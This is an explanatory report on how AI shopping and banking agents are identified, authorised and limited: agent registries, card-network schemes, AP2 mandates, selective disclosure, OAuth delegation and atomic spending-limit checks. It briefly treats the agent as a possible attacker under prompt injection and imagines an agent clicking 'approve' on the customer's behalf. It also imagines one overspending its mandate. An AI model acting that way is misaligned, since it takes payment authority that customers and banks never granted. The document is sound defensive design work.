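Banks must verify the identity of new customers, a process they call "know your customer". The payments industry has borrowed the phrase for checks on AI agents and the companies behind them. Visa vets them through Visa Intelligent Commerce, its program for agent payments, according to Digital Transactions. A provider must complete Visa's onboarding to get working credentials, and registered providers must check customers' instructions and keep records. Mastercard certifies agents for its own program. American Express also involves the cardholder, who links particular agents to her card in its app and can review those links there.

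A registry entry can be very short, because a shop only needs it to match a key to an agent. One of Cloudflare's examples uses the key name "visa/chatgpt-prod", from which a shop could tell whose agent it is. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), another draft, proposes a fuller record called a signature agent card. It borrows its fields from an existing system for registering apps that connect to online accounts, where an entry can include the app's name, contact addresses, a link to its privacy policy and its public keys. These details would help a bank contact someone when an agent malfunctions, but they are only the operator's own claims unless someone checks them.

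The registry withdraws an agent's listing by removing its key. Shops don't notice at once, because they save copies of keys to avoid fetching them for every request. In an example from Meunier and Major, a saved copy lasts for 24 hours, so a shop could accept a delisted agent for up to a day. Cloudflare's toolkit also keeps using saved keys if it can't reach Visa's directory. The toolkit's suggested precaution against outages is to keep keys longer, which would also delay withdrawals. Visa can probably stop an agent's payments sooner than its visits to shops, because Visa issues a token for each purchase and can refuse to issue more.

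Registries offer less protection to a customer who is choosing an agent. Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) warns that criminals may build agents that impersonate trusted brands and get people to reveal personal information in conversation. It presents the Trusted Agent Protocol as one defense, but the protocol is designed for shops to check agents and doesn't let customers do so. A criminal who has tricked a customer into revealing her card number can also type it into an ordinary checkout page without identifying any agent.

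### Competing schemes

Visa and Mastercard both build on Web Bot Auth, but each began with its own directory of registered agents. An operator that wants both networks to approve its agent therefore has to register it twice, although a shop can use much of the same software to check both registrations.

The sources differ on how widely shops use these schemes. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) reports that both networks have processed agents' transactions in production since December 2025. Cloudflare's toolkit page describes live pilots of Visa's protocol and says Cloudflare will support Mastercard's once the specification is ready for merchants. Both accounts could be right, because a network can process a payment made with an agent's token even if the shop never checks a signed request.

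KYAPay, an open protocol from the American start-up Skyfire, isn't tied to one card network. American Banker describes it as a way to create portable identity signals that work with websites' existing bot filters. A shop could then identify an agent before checkout.

In September, Adams (2026) reported in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* that Visa and Mastercard are also working with Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore, on a shared "know your agent" protocol. The protocol could spare providers from registering separately with each network if the networks also agree to accept each other's checks.

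The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that identifies an organization in financial transactions. The company behind an agent can prove its identity online with the verifiable version, a signed credential called a vLEI. A bank could learn more from a vLEI than from the web address used in Web Bot Auth, which may belong to anyone, because a vLEI leads to a registered organization that the bank can contact or sue.

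GLEIF's working paper, which doesn't represent the foundation's official position, proposes adding Agent Mandate Credentials. With these, an agent could prove which organization it works for and what powers that organization has given it. For example, if a bakery's AI agent pays a flour mill's invoices, the bakery's bank could confirm that the agent works for the bakery and may pay suppliers. According to the paper, companies will probably use many agents, some only briefly, and create and cancel their credentials often, which could be difficult if an outside organization has to issue or confirm a credential at each step.

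| Scheme | Who runs it | Status | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | An IETF working group develops it, and each provider publishes its own keys | Draft, already in use | The website that receives the request, which could be a shop's or a bank's |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Published specification, in use | The merchant. The issuer doesn't receive the signed request, but the payment token may help it recognize an agent |
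| Agent Pay | Mastercard | In use | The merchant checks the signature, and the issuer can recognize an agent's payment by its token |
| KYAPay | Skyfire | Published protocol | The merchant's security systems |
| Shared "know your agent" protocol | Visa, Mastercard and Ant International | In development | Unclear |
| vLEI and Agent Mandate Credentials | GLEIF oversees the vLEI, and companies would control their agents' powers | The vLEI is in use, and the agent credentials are a proposal | Any bank or business that checks the credential |

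For an issuer, the last column matters most. A shop may know which agent placed an order while the customer's bank sees an ordinary card payment. Mastercard tells merchants that agents can't pay with a card the shop has on file, even after logging in to the customer's account, because the issuer can identify an agent's payment only if it comes with an agent token. FIS's product for issuers is meant to address the same problem.

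### Who decides which agents get in

A registry gives its owner power over companies that may compete with it. Cloudflare planned a setting that would automatically let agents registered with Visa or Mastercard past a merchant site's other bot defenses. If a shop uses this setting and blocks most other automated traffic, an agent needs a card network's approval even to look at prices. That would shut out an agent that only compares prices, or one that pays by bank transfer and sends the card networks no business. GLEIF's paper also warns against locking companies into one platform, although GLEIF promotes its own credential.

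Visa says it will align its protocol with the work of the IETF and other standards bodies, and is working with Coinbase on compatibility with x402 payments. This should make it easier for different systems to read each other's signatures, but a provider that Visa rejects would still have no right to be listed. Merchants don't have to rely on Visa's list, however. Web Bot Auth requires no earlier relationship between an agent and a website, so a shop can admit any agent it likes. A bank could also keep its own list of vetted providers and use their signatures to recognize agents on its banking site. But a small shop will probably use whatever list comes with its security software.

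People who run their own agents have a harder time proving who operates them. Someone who installs open-source shopping software at home can publish a key on her own website and sign her requests correctly, but no shop will recognize the address. Meunier and Major say an agent can earn trust by using the same address over time. This is slow for an agent that visits most shops only once, and shops have good reason to distrust new addresses because a criminal can abandon one and create another. A shop could let unknown agents browse but require the customer to approve the payment. GLEIF's credentials don't help much here because they are for organizations, not individuals.

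Even a large provider can't safely put the same private key in every copy of an agent that runs on customers' computers, because anyone who installed the software could extract the key and sign as the provider. The provider could instead give each copy a separate key, or keep the key on its own servers and sign requests there. The second method lets the provider see which sites each customer's agent visits.

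### What the shop learns about the customer

A person can browse most shops without giving her name, but her agent may reveal it. Lohe and Allen describe a signed browsing request as proof that the agent may look around "on behalf of a specific Visa cardholder". The browsing example in *Crate tap_mcp_bridge*, the documentation for an independent software library that implements Visa's protocol, sends a customer number, country, postal code, IP address and device type. For purchases, Cloudflare's guide adds an e-mail address, a loyalty number and a reference to the customer's card account, and describes these as the cleanest customer identifiers a merchant will ever get from a bot.

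Mastercard's guide promotes customer recognition as a way to offer loyalty discounts and personalized prices. Personalized prices can also be higher, so a customer who sends her agent to find the cheapest laptop may not want it to reveal her identity before it has seen the price. The guide also lists tracking across merchants as a risk, and its remedy is for merchants to use the identifiers only for their intended purpose. This relies on merchants to comply, because the technology doesn't prevent them from comparing records.

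The networks can reply that shops already collect most of this information at checkout, and that signing it prevents tampering. Some of it is also optional. The agent could reduce the problem by identifying only its provider while it compares prices, and sending the customer's details once she decides to buy. Web Bot Auth supports this because it doesn't identify the customer.

Merchants also get conflicting advice about what to tell customers. Cloudflare's guide says merchants don't need to tell customers about the checks, because these take place between the agent and the merchant. Mastercard's guide tells merchants to show customers how they use data supplied by agents. Mastercard's advice is safer, since customers can't object to their agents sending data if they don't know about it.

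### Stolen keys

Someone who steals a provider's private key can sign requests that appear to come from the provider's agent. Those requests could get past bot filters at every shop that trusts the provider, so one stolen key could affect far more people than one stolen password. Meunier and Major's draft has no way to cancel the key everywhere at once. The provider has to remove it from its directory and wait for each website to refresh its saved copy of the directory.

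The draft describes short signature lifetimes as the only faster remedy. They limit the damage from a copied signature, but a thief who has the key can keep making new signatures. Keeping saved keys for less time would help more, but would require fetching them more often. The library's documentation also recommends storing keys in hardware that makes them hard to copy, and using a different key for each merchant so that a key stolen from one merchant's connection would be useless at the others.

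In Visa's protocol, a thief who has only an agent's stolen key can probably browse as the agent but not spend a customer's money through it, because the key doesn't let him create the ID token that Visa signs for a customer or the payment token for her purchase. If he has broken into the agent provider's servers, he may also control the systems that request payment tokens. Requiring the customer to approve each purchase, for example with a fingerprint check on her phone, could still stop him.

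## How a customer's instruction becomes a signed mandate

A shop that recognizes a registered AI agent still can't tell what the customer asked the agent to buy. A mandate turns an instruction such as "a laptop for at most $500" into limits a computer can check. The most detailed public design is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025.

The names of its mandates have changed since then. The first version had an Intent Mandate, which recorded what an absent customer wanted, and a Cart Mandate, which recorded the exact order a customer had approved. A Payment Mandate showed the card network that an agent was involved and referred to the other two, as Zinc's *What is AP2* explains. Version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026, has a Checkout Mandate for what the agent may buy and a Payment Mandate for what it may pay. Either can be *open*, setting limits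 for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet, or *closed*, covering one particular order. The open mandates roughly replace the Intent Mandate, and the closed Checkout Mandate replaces the Cart Mandate.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes five roles, though one company can fill several. The AI agent finds the goods. The shop sells them, and its payment processor collects the money. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the customer's payment details and releases a payment token for the purchase. The customer reads and approves the mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary software without an AI model.

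Ordinary software must also carry out every check on a mandate. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the protocol's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat the agent itself as a possible attacker.

### When the customer approves the purchase

In the simpler flow, the customer is present at the end and sees the final order:

1. She asks for a laptop costing at most $500. The agent fills a cart at a shop, which signs a record of the order with the item, the price of $480 and the terms.
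2. The agent picks one of her cards from the credential provider and drafts a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate.
3. The trusted surface shows her both. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop checks that the mandate matches the current order and starts the payment.
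6. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order. The issuer then approves or declines the payment as usual.
7. The shop and the processor each sign a receipt.

The shop, the issuer or the credential provider can still ask for more proof along the way, such as a 3-D Secure check.

### When the agent buys alone

If the customer will be away, she signs limits in advance:

1. On Monday, the agent repeats back what it thinks she wants and drafts open mandates with those limits.
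2. The trusted surface shows her the limits. She approves them, and the surface signs the mandates, which include the agent's public key. She then leaves.
3. On Thursday, the agent finds a laptop, and the shop signs a record of the order.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for that order and signs them with its own private key.
5. It sends both Payment Mandates, open and closed, to the credential provider, which compares the amount and the payee with her limits before it releases a token.
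6. It sends the token and both Checkout Mandates to the shop, which compares the order with her limits on items and sellers.
7. The processor, the issuer and the receipts follow as before.

A shop that can't tell whether an order meets the limits can return an error that brings the customer back to approve it herself.

Only the first flow fits the strong customer authentication rules in Britain and the EU, because a customer who signs limits in advance hasn't approved a specific amount and payee.

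| Message | Who writes it | Who signs it | What it contains | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order record | Shop | Shop | Items, prices and terms | The shop, when the record comes back inside a mandate |
| Open Checkout Mandate | AI agent | Customer, or agent provider for her | Acceptable items and sellers, the agent's key, expiry | Shop |
| Open Payment Mandate | AI agent | Customer, or agent provider for her | Limits on amount and payee, the agent's key, expiry | Credential provider, payment processor and sometimes the network |
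| Closed Checkout Mandate | AI agent | As above if she is present, and otherwise the AI agent | The shop's signed order record | Shop |
| Closed Payment Mandate | AI agent | As above if she is present, and otherwise the AI agent | Payee, amount, card and a digest of the order record | Credential provider, payment processor and sometimes the network |
| Checkout Receipt | Shop | Shop | Result and order number | Anyone who later examines a dispute |
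| Payment Receipt | Payment processor | Payment processor | Result and payment number | Anyone who later examines a dispute |

The digest ties the two closed mandates together. If someone attaches the Payment Mandate to a different order, the digests no longer match.

The table lists "customer, or agent provider for her" because AP2 allows two arrangements. In one, an outside organization, which could be her bank, issues a credential to the customer's wallet, and the wallet signs the mandate with the credential's key. In the other, the agent provider shows her the mandate in its own app and signs it with its own key. The second is easier to set up, but the signature proves only that the provider vouches for her approval. If she and the provider later disagree about whether she approved $500 or $1,900, the main evidence is a mandate that the provider itself signed.

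### A mandate for the laptop

Suppose the customer is going to be away, and the agent has found two suitable models at two shops. Her open Checkout Mandate might look like this, in simplified form:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "checkout.line_items",
      "items": [{
        "id": "laptop",
        "quantity": 1,
        "acceptable_items": [
          { "id": "A14-256", "title": "14-inch laptop, 256 GB" },
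          { "id": "B15-512", "title": "15-inch laptop, 512 GB" }
        ]
      }]
    },
    { "type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
      "allowed": [
        { "id": "shop-1", "name": "Laptop World" },
        { "id": "shop-2", "name": "Notebook Barn" }
      ]
    }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "(the agent's public key)" },
  "exp": 1780086400
}
```

The price limit goes in the open Payment Mandate:

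```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 50000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [
        { "id": "shop-1", "name": "Laptop World" },
        { "id": "shop-2", "name": "Notebook Barn" }
      ]
    },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "(digest of the Checkout Mandate)" }
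  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "(the agent's public key)" },
  "exp": 1780086400
}
```

Both mandates expire on Friday evening, and only software with the agent's private key can use them. The $500 maximum is written as 50000 because the documentation defines the field in cents, but the example below that definition gives a maximum of 100.50. If two programs interpret the field differently, a $500 limit could become $5 or $50,000.

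AP2 has no standard way to specify a kind of product, such as "a laptop". The customer can list particular products or leave the item open, in which case the agent could buy anything the two shops sell for up to $500. In the documentation's example, the customer asks for two concert tickets and adds "make sure we're close to the main stage". The agent could express that only by listing the tickets for suitable seats. Developers can define new kinds of limits, but a shop or wallet that doesn't recognize a limit has to treat the check as failed.

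### Running the checks

| Check | A: $480 laptop | B: $1,900 laptop | C: $480 to a fake shop | D: criminal's software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the customer's agent sign, before Friday's expiry? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is the laptop on the list? | Yes | Perhaps | The fake shop won't object | No valid mandate to check |
| Is the seller on the list? | Yes | Yes | Only if the agent put it there | No valid mandate to check |
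| Is the price at most $500? | Yes | **No** | Yes | No valid mandate to check |
| Result | The payment proceeds | The credential provider refuses it | It **may pass** | The credential provider refuses it |

In case B, the credential provider compares the $1,900 amount with the $500 limit, returns a signed error and withholds the payment token. The shop's own check might still pass, because the standard limits in a Checkout Mandate cover items and sellers but not price. The $500 limit is sent to the credential provider, the payment processor and perhaps the network.

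That could matter in court if the payment goes through anyway, because a shop that never received the limit can claim that the agent had apparent authority. The customer could answer that the shop's payment processor saw the limit, since agency law often treats what an agent learns while working for a principal as known to the principal. Putting the price limit in both mandates would be simpler, but it would require a new kind of limit for the Checkout Mandate.

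The check also depends on what the customer signed. If the agent misheard her on Monday and wrote 190000, and she approved the screen without reading it, case B would pass every check.

In case C, the customer's main protection is the list of sellers. The fake shop is unlikely to reject its own order, but the credential provider also checks the payee and refuses the payment if the fake shop isn't on the list. The payment passes if the customer allowed any seller, or if the agent found the fake shop on Monday and she approved it along with the others. A short list of shops she knows therefore protects her best, though it also stops the agent from finding a bargain at a new shop.

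The criminal in case D has a card number but no mandate, so he can't get a token from the credential provider. He can still use the stolen number at an ordinary checkout. If he also got the mandates and the agent's private key, he could use them to spend at most $500, and only at the two shops. But AP2's standard limits don't include a delivery address, so he could have the laptop sent to himself.

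### Showing each party only its part

A mandate can reveal more than the customer would like. Laptop World doesn't need to know that she is also considering Notebook Barn, and it might charge more if it learned that she would pay $500. AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent both address this with selective disclosure, which works as follows:

1. Before anyone signs the mandate, software adds a random value to each private entry, such as the name of a permitted shop, and computes a digest of the two together.
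2. The mandate contains only the digests, and the signature covers those.
3. At Laptop World, the agent reveals the entry for Laptop World and its random value. The shop computes the digest again and finds it in the signed mandate.
4. The entry for Notebook Barn stays hidden behind its digest.

Without the random values, Laptop World could compute digests for every shop it could think of and see which ones matched. The trusted surface can also add dummy digests so Laptop World can't count the competitors on the list.

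Under AP2, the agent must reveal only the entries that each check needs. The shop sees the order, and the credential provider sees the amount and the payee. In a dispute, someone can use the shared digest to match the two sets of entries.

### Mastercard's tokens and Verifiable Intent

Mastercard's Agent Pay separates the means of payment from the record of permission. The agent pays with its own token, and Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* says these tokens allow "programmable transaction-level controls". A $500 cap would stop case B without anyone reading the customer's instruction. But the token can't show that she asked for a laptop, so a $480 television would go through.

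Verifiable Intent supplies the record. Mastercard developed it with Google to work alongside AP2. Legal Context Protocol, a third-party guide, describes its three layers:

- **Identity.** The issuer signs a credential that links the customer to her card. It lasts about a year.
- **Intent.** The customer signs her limits, which can cover amounts, categories of merchant, dates and places. This layer lasts about 15 minutes if she approves the purchase herself, and between 24 hours and 30 days if the agent buys alone.
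- **Action.** If the agent buys alone, it signs a record of what it did, which lasts about five minutes.

The first layer is a stronger start to this chain than an AP2 mandate signed by the agent provider, because the card's issuing bank has confirmed whose key it is. Limits by merchant category are also more flexible, since the customer could allow any electronics shop instead of naming two. That makes bargains easier to find, but it also allows a fake shop registered as an electronics seller, as in case C.

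Borthwick, who has drafted an extension, points out that the limits describe the transaction but not outside conditions a careful buyer would check, such as whether the account has enough money.

The shop, the issuer and anyone resolving a dispute each receive only the data they need, and none sees the full record, according to Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments*. The shop checks that the customer allowed the purchase, while the issuer looks for patterns of fraud. This protects the customer's privacy, but an issuer that wants to know why the agent bought the laptop may have to ask for more data.

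Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent in March 2026 and planned to build it into Agent Pay in the following months. The specification is still a draft, version 0.1, according to Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*. A payment made with an Agent Pay token therefore doesn't necessarily come with a signed record of the customer's limits.

### OpenAI, Stripe and American Express

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe announced on 29 September 2025, is simpler. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, an online comparison with AP2, it connects an AI assistant directly to a shop's checkout and pays with Stripe's Shared Payment Token. The customer chooses a laptop in the chat, the shop returns the full price, and she confirms the order. OpenAI then obtains a token that works only at that shop, up to a set amount and for a short time. The shop charges the token through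 Stripe and remains the seller.

In the original design, the customer doesn't sign a mandate. The token's spending limit comes from the order she confirmed, not from what she first asked for. If the agent offers her a $1,900 laptop and she confirms without looking, the token will cover $1,900. The token does prevent the shop from charging more than that, or a thief from using it elsewhere.

American Express requires the agent to also send it the customer's authenticated purchase intent. Because American Express is often both the network and the issuer, it can compare this record with the charge directly, whereas a bank that issues Visa or Mastercard cards depends on what the network passes on.

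| | AP2 | Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | Agentic Commerce Protocol | American Express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of permission | Signed Checkout and Payment Mandates | Signed layers for identity, intent and action | The order the customer confirmed, which she doesn't sign | The purchase intent the customer confirmed |
| Who signs or confirms | The customer or the agent provider, and the agent if it buys alone | The issuer, the customer, and the agent if it buys alone | The customer confirms in the chat | The customer authenticates, and the agent sends the record |
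| What reaches the issuer | A card payment, perhaps with the Payment Mandate or a signal that an agent took part | An agent's token, and the parts of the record it needs | A card payment, with the token's limits held by the processor | The purchase intent, if American Express issued the card |
| How the customer withdraws permission | She cancels in the agent's app if it allows this, waits for expiry, or blocks the card | She waits for expiry, or the issuer suspends the token | The company that obtained the token cancels it, or it expires | She reviews the agents linked to her card in the American Express app |
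| Evidence for a dispute | Mandates and receipts, spread among several companies | The signed layers, if the agent used them | Records held by the shop, the processor and the AI company | The purchase intent and the charge |
| Use so far | Sample code with simulated payment companies, and an extension for shops | Agent Pay handles live payments. Verifiable Intent is a draft | OpenAI launched it with purchases inside ChatGPT | ChatGPT Wallet is the first product to use the kit |

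The weakest part of AP2 may be how customers cancel a mandate. AP2 recommends that agents let customers manage their active mandates and that mandates expire as soon as practical, but it has no central place to cancel one. A customer who loses trust in an agent would have to rely on that agent's own app to stop it, or ask her bank to block the card.

For AP2 to apply, both the shop and the agent's platform must also declare that they support it. This requirement comes from *AP2 Mandates*, the extension for shops in the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which agents and shops can use to exchange product lists and orders.

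Purchases by agents are growing faster than the use of mandates. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) cites Meta's statement that purchases through its Muse agent averaged over $200, but doesn't report how Muse records customers' permission. Customers may prefer to stay involved in purchases anyway. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% of consumers said they would let AI agents search for and compare products, but only 37% would let them authorize payments.

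### Who governs the specifications

On 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, announced that it would develop standards for payments by agents. Google contributed AP2, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent. Google described the step as "transitioning ownership", according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. The published draft of Verifiable Intent still lists Mastercard as its maintainer.

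Neither document is a FIDO standard yet. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* explains that the alliance's payments group will evaluate both and develop its own specifications from them. A bank that builds on version 0.2 of AP2 may therefore have to change its software later. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the payments group. A second group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, works on how agents authenticate themselves and receive delegated authority.

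OpenAI and Stripe maintain the Agentic Commerce Protocol themselves, and American Express controls its own kit.

EMVCo, which six card networks own, is working on a different problem, which is that a signed mandate can state a limit of $300 a month for groceries but can't record how much the agent has already spent. If the agent has made three purchases totaling $260 in a month, a fourth for $70 is within the limit by itself but brings the total to $330. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* uses a similar budget to explain EMVCo's proposal.

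AP2 has a budget limit, which requires whoever checks the mandate to keep a running total. This works if every purchase goes through one wallet, but if the agent uses two, neither wallet has the full total. The budget also doesn't reset, so a monthly allowance would need a new mandate each month.

In a draft framework of 1 September, EMVCo (2026) proposed "Intent Services", a shared layer where payment companies could register a customer's instruction, look it up and update its status before, during and after a purchase. EMVCo says this would complement signed records such as Verifiable Intent. Comments closed on 30 September, and the framework was still in development in October. Intent Services would solve the budget problem, but a shared record of what customers intend to buy would also be valuable to thieves and advertisers, so the risk depends largely on who is allowed to look it up.

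EMVCo may also write specifications for identifying agents and marking card payments that involve one, so that issuers could recognize them.

### Whether a mandate decides who pays

None of these specifications assigns liability for a mistaken purchase. AP2's stated aim is to provide "supporting evidence that helps payment networks establish accountability and liability principles". EMVCo's draft is a technical consultation that nobody has to adopt. American Express comes closest with its promise to cardholders to cover agents' errors, but that promise is separate from the specifications.

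The evidence could still settle many factual disputes. If a customer complained about a $1,900 laptop bought under AP2, an investigator would check the signatures, recompute the digest of the shop's order record, and confirm that both mandates and both receipts refer to the same order. These checks would show what the customer approved and what the shop sold.

Someone has to collect the documents first. The issuer may be able to get the Payment Mandate from the network, but the shop and the agent hold the Checkout Mandate, which lists what the agent bought. AP2 suggests requesting it automatically, using the digest as a reference number, but leaves that for a later version. It also doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the records. A customer can dispute a card charge weeks after the purchase, and by then the agent provider may have deleted its copy.

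If a credential provider releases a token for $1,900 when the mandate is for $500, it has broken AP2's rules. But the protocol doesn't entitle the customer, the shop or the issuer to compensation, so whoever bears the loss could recover it only through a contract with the credential provider, a network rule or a court.

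## How a bank can give an AI agent limited access to an account

A customer may want an AI agent to watch her balance or pay her electricity bill from her checking account. There may be no shop or card network involved to check the agent's mandate. The bank can enforce limits on the agent itself, because it holds the money and processes every payment that leaves the account, but it first has to distinguish the agent from the customer.

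### Impersonation and delegation

An agent that logs in with the customer's password is impersonating her, even if she asked it to log in. It can do anything she can do on the website, and the bank records its actions as hers. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* describes banks finding personal AI agents working this way. With delegation, the bank knows that a named agent is acting for a named customer, and can allow the agent to do less than she can.

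*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online login, argues that agents should use delegated access instead of impersonating users. One reason is that delegation leaves more informative records. Suppose a customer says she didn't send a $300 payment. If an agent made the payment using her password, the bank's log shows only her login. If she had delegated access, the log shows which agent made the payment and under what permission. The bank can then question the agent's provider and block the agent without locking the customer out of her account.

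Delegation works only if the agent connects through an interface the bank has built for software. South points out that an agent using the bank's website through a browser bypasses that interface's controls. Signed web requests could identify the agent's provider, but they wouldn't limit what the agent can do on the site. A bank that offers limited access therefore still has a reason to discourage customers from sharing passwords.

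### Setting up the connection

The usual standard for delegated access is OAuth, which lets a person give one program limited access to an account held elsewhere without revealing her password. Many budgeting apps already connect to banks this way. For an AI agent that pays bills, the process could work as follows:

1. The agent provider registers with the bank, which checks the company and records the agent's public key.
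2. The customer asks the agent to connect. The agent sends her to the bank's website or app with a list of the permissions it wants.
3. She logs in at the bank, which shows her the list. She can remove permissions, lower the limits or refuse altogether.
4. The bank sends the agent's software a one-time code, which the software exchanges for an access token. This is a piece of data that stands for her permission and expires within minutes.
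5. The agent presents the token with each request, along with a fresh signature made with its private key. The bank checks both.
6. When the token expires, the software requests a new one. The bank issues it only if her permission is still in force.
7. She can review the permission on the bank's website and cancel it there.

South warns that some systems neglect the first step by letting any program register itself automatically, which creates many anonymous programs that no company is accountable for.

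If the agent controls the customer's browser, it could click "approve" itself in the third step. The bank can prevent this by asking for approval on a device the agent doesn't control, for example with a fingerprint on the customer's phone.

Basic OAuth permissions are often broad, such as "read accounts" or "make payments". An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program ask for something more exact. In simplified form, a customer's permission for two bills might look like this:

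```json
{
  "type": "agent_bill_payment",
  "actions": ["read_balance", "pay"],
  "account": "checking",
  "payees": ["City Power", "Hillside Insurance"],
  "currency": "USD",
  "max_per_payment": "300.00",
  "max_per_month": "500.00",
  "expires": "2027-03-31"
}
```

The extension provides the format, but whoever runs the interface chooses the fields. Unless banks agree on common fields, an agent provider will have to write different software for each bank.

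Most customers won't write limits in this form. South suggests that an AI model could translate an ordinary sentence into exact rules, which conventional software would enforce. The customer would approve the sentence, but it would be safer to show her the rules as well, because if the model turned "about $50 a week" into $500 a week, the bank would enforce the wrong limit.

Other standards handle the remaining parts of the process:

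| Job | Standard | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the one-time code | PKCE | Only the program that began the request can exchange the code for a token |
| Name both parties | The "actor" field in OAuth Token Exchange | The token identifies the customer and, separately, the agent acting for her |
| Make a stolen token useless | DPoP or mutual TLS | The token works only with the agent's private key |
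| Check for cancellation | Token introspection | The company receiving a token asks the issuer whether it is still valid |
| Ask the customer later | CIBA | The bank sends an approval request to her phone while the agent continues with other work |
| Secure high-risk connections | FAPI | A stricter version of OAuth that requires key-bound tokens and records of consent |

Most of these standards predate AI agents, so a bank could build much of this now. South considers them adequate when one organization controls the accounts and the permissions, and the customer is present. They are less adequate for an agent that works for days across several companies, such as a financial adviser that combines data from a bank, a broker and a credit agency, because no single company can vouch for all the permissions.

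### Cancelling access

If the bank checks its own records each time the agent makes a request, it can stop the agent as soon as the customer cancels. This is a large advantage over a mandate that she can cancel only in the agent's app. Cancelling on the bank's website may also help her legally, because it should count as the notice that, under Regulation E, ends her responsibility for the agent's transfers.

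Cancelling is harder if the agent has passed some of its power to another agent. Suppose the bill-paying agent uses a second agent to read bills. The second agent needs to know when each bill is due but doesn't need to make payments, so its permission should be narrower. South describes two ways to arrange this. The first agent can ask the bank for a more limited token, which takes longer but lets the bank see and cancel both tokens. Or it can use a type of token that lets it add restrictions without contacting the bank, but the bank may then have no quick way to tell everyone who relies on the token that the customer has cancelled.

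For payments, the first method seems clearly better, because a bank should know who is using an account. A bank could also forbid agents from passing on their permission. Where cancelling a credential might be slow, South proposes limiting how many times an agent can use it. A thief who steals a credential with two uses left can make at most two payments, however long the cancellation takes.

### What the bank checks before it pays

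A valid token gets the agent's request to the bank, which must then decide whether to pay. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a detailed set of checks for this moment. All five of them are executives of ChainIT, the company whose product the paper presents. Applied to the customer's two bills, checks like theirs could work as follows:

| Check | What the bank establishes | Example of a problem | Likely result |
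|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The registered agent signed this request | Someone presents a copied token without the agent's key | Refuse |
| Permission | The customer's permission is in force and covers payments | She cancelled it yesterday | Refuse |
| Payee | The money is going to an approved payee at the usual account | City Power's latest bill has new bank details | Ask the customer |
| Amount | The payment is within the limit for one payment | The bill is for $340, and the limit is $300 | Ask the customer |
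| Running total | Enough of the monthly limit remains | The bill is for $300, and $200 remains | Ask the customer |
| Risk | The payment doesn't resemble known fraud | The agent suddenly sends twenty requests in a minute | Hold the payment and investigate |

If every check passes, the bank pays without contacting the customer.

The bank can keep the running total more easily here than under AP2, because it sees every payment from the account. But it can't count what the agent spends from an account or card at another bank.

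Blackburn and colleagues also make the checks stricter for riskier payments. For a small payment to a familiar payee, a company may rely on a recent saved copy of the agent's status. For a new payee, a large sum or an irreversible payment, it must get the current status. The difference matters most when a payment processor does the checking, since a bank can consult its own records.

If the bank asks the customer to approve a payment, her approval should apply only to the payment she saw. Blackburn and colleagues tie the approval to a digest of the payee, destination account, amount and other details, so the bank has to ask again if any of these change. This goes further than British and EU rules, which already require approval to be linked to the amount and payee.

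### Why the bank must reserve the money first

Suppose the agent has a monthly limit of $500 and hasn't spent anything yet. It sends two $300 payments at the same moment, one for electricity and one for insurance. If the bank checks the total before paying but updates it only afterward, both payments can pass.

| What happens | Bank updates the total after paying | Bank reserves the money first |
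|---|---|---|
| The electricity payment arrives | The total is $0, so $300 is within the limit | The bank reserves $300, leaving $200 |
| The insurance payment arrives an instant later | The total is still $0, so $300 is within the limit | Only $200 remains, so the bank doesn't pay |
| The bank finishes processing | The agent has spent $600 | The agent has spent $300 |

Each check was correct when the bank made it, but the second took place before the first payment changed the total. Ten such payments could total $3,000 against the same $500 limit. People rarely send several payments in the same fraction of a second, but software easily can, and a customer may have several agents sharing one limit.

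The bank fixes this by checking the limit and reserving the money in a single step that no other payment can interrupt (an atomic operation). Card issuers do something similar when they approve a purchase and reduce the customer's available credit before settlement.

The bank also has to release reservations correctly. If the electricity payment fails, the $300 should become available again, or the agent won't be able to pay the insurance even though it has spent nothing. If the bank loses contact with the payment network and doesn't know whether the payment went through, it should keep the reservation until it finds out. Blackburn and colleagues warn against simply resending such a payment, because the payee might receive the money twice. Giving each payment its own reference number lets the network detect a repeat.

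A reservation should also last while a customer decides whether to approve a payment. Otherwise, another payment could use up the limit before she answers.

### Business accounts

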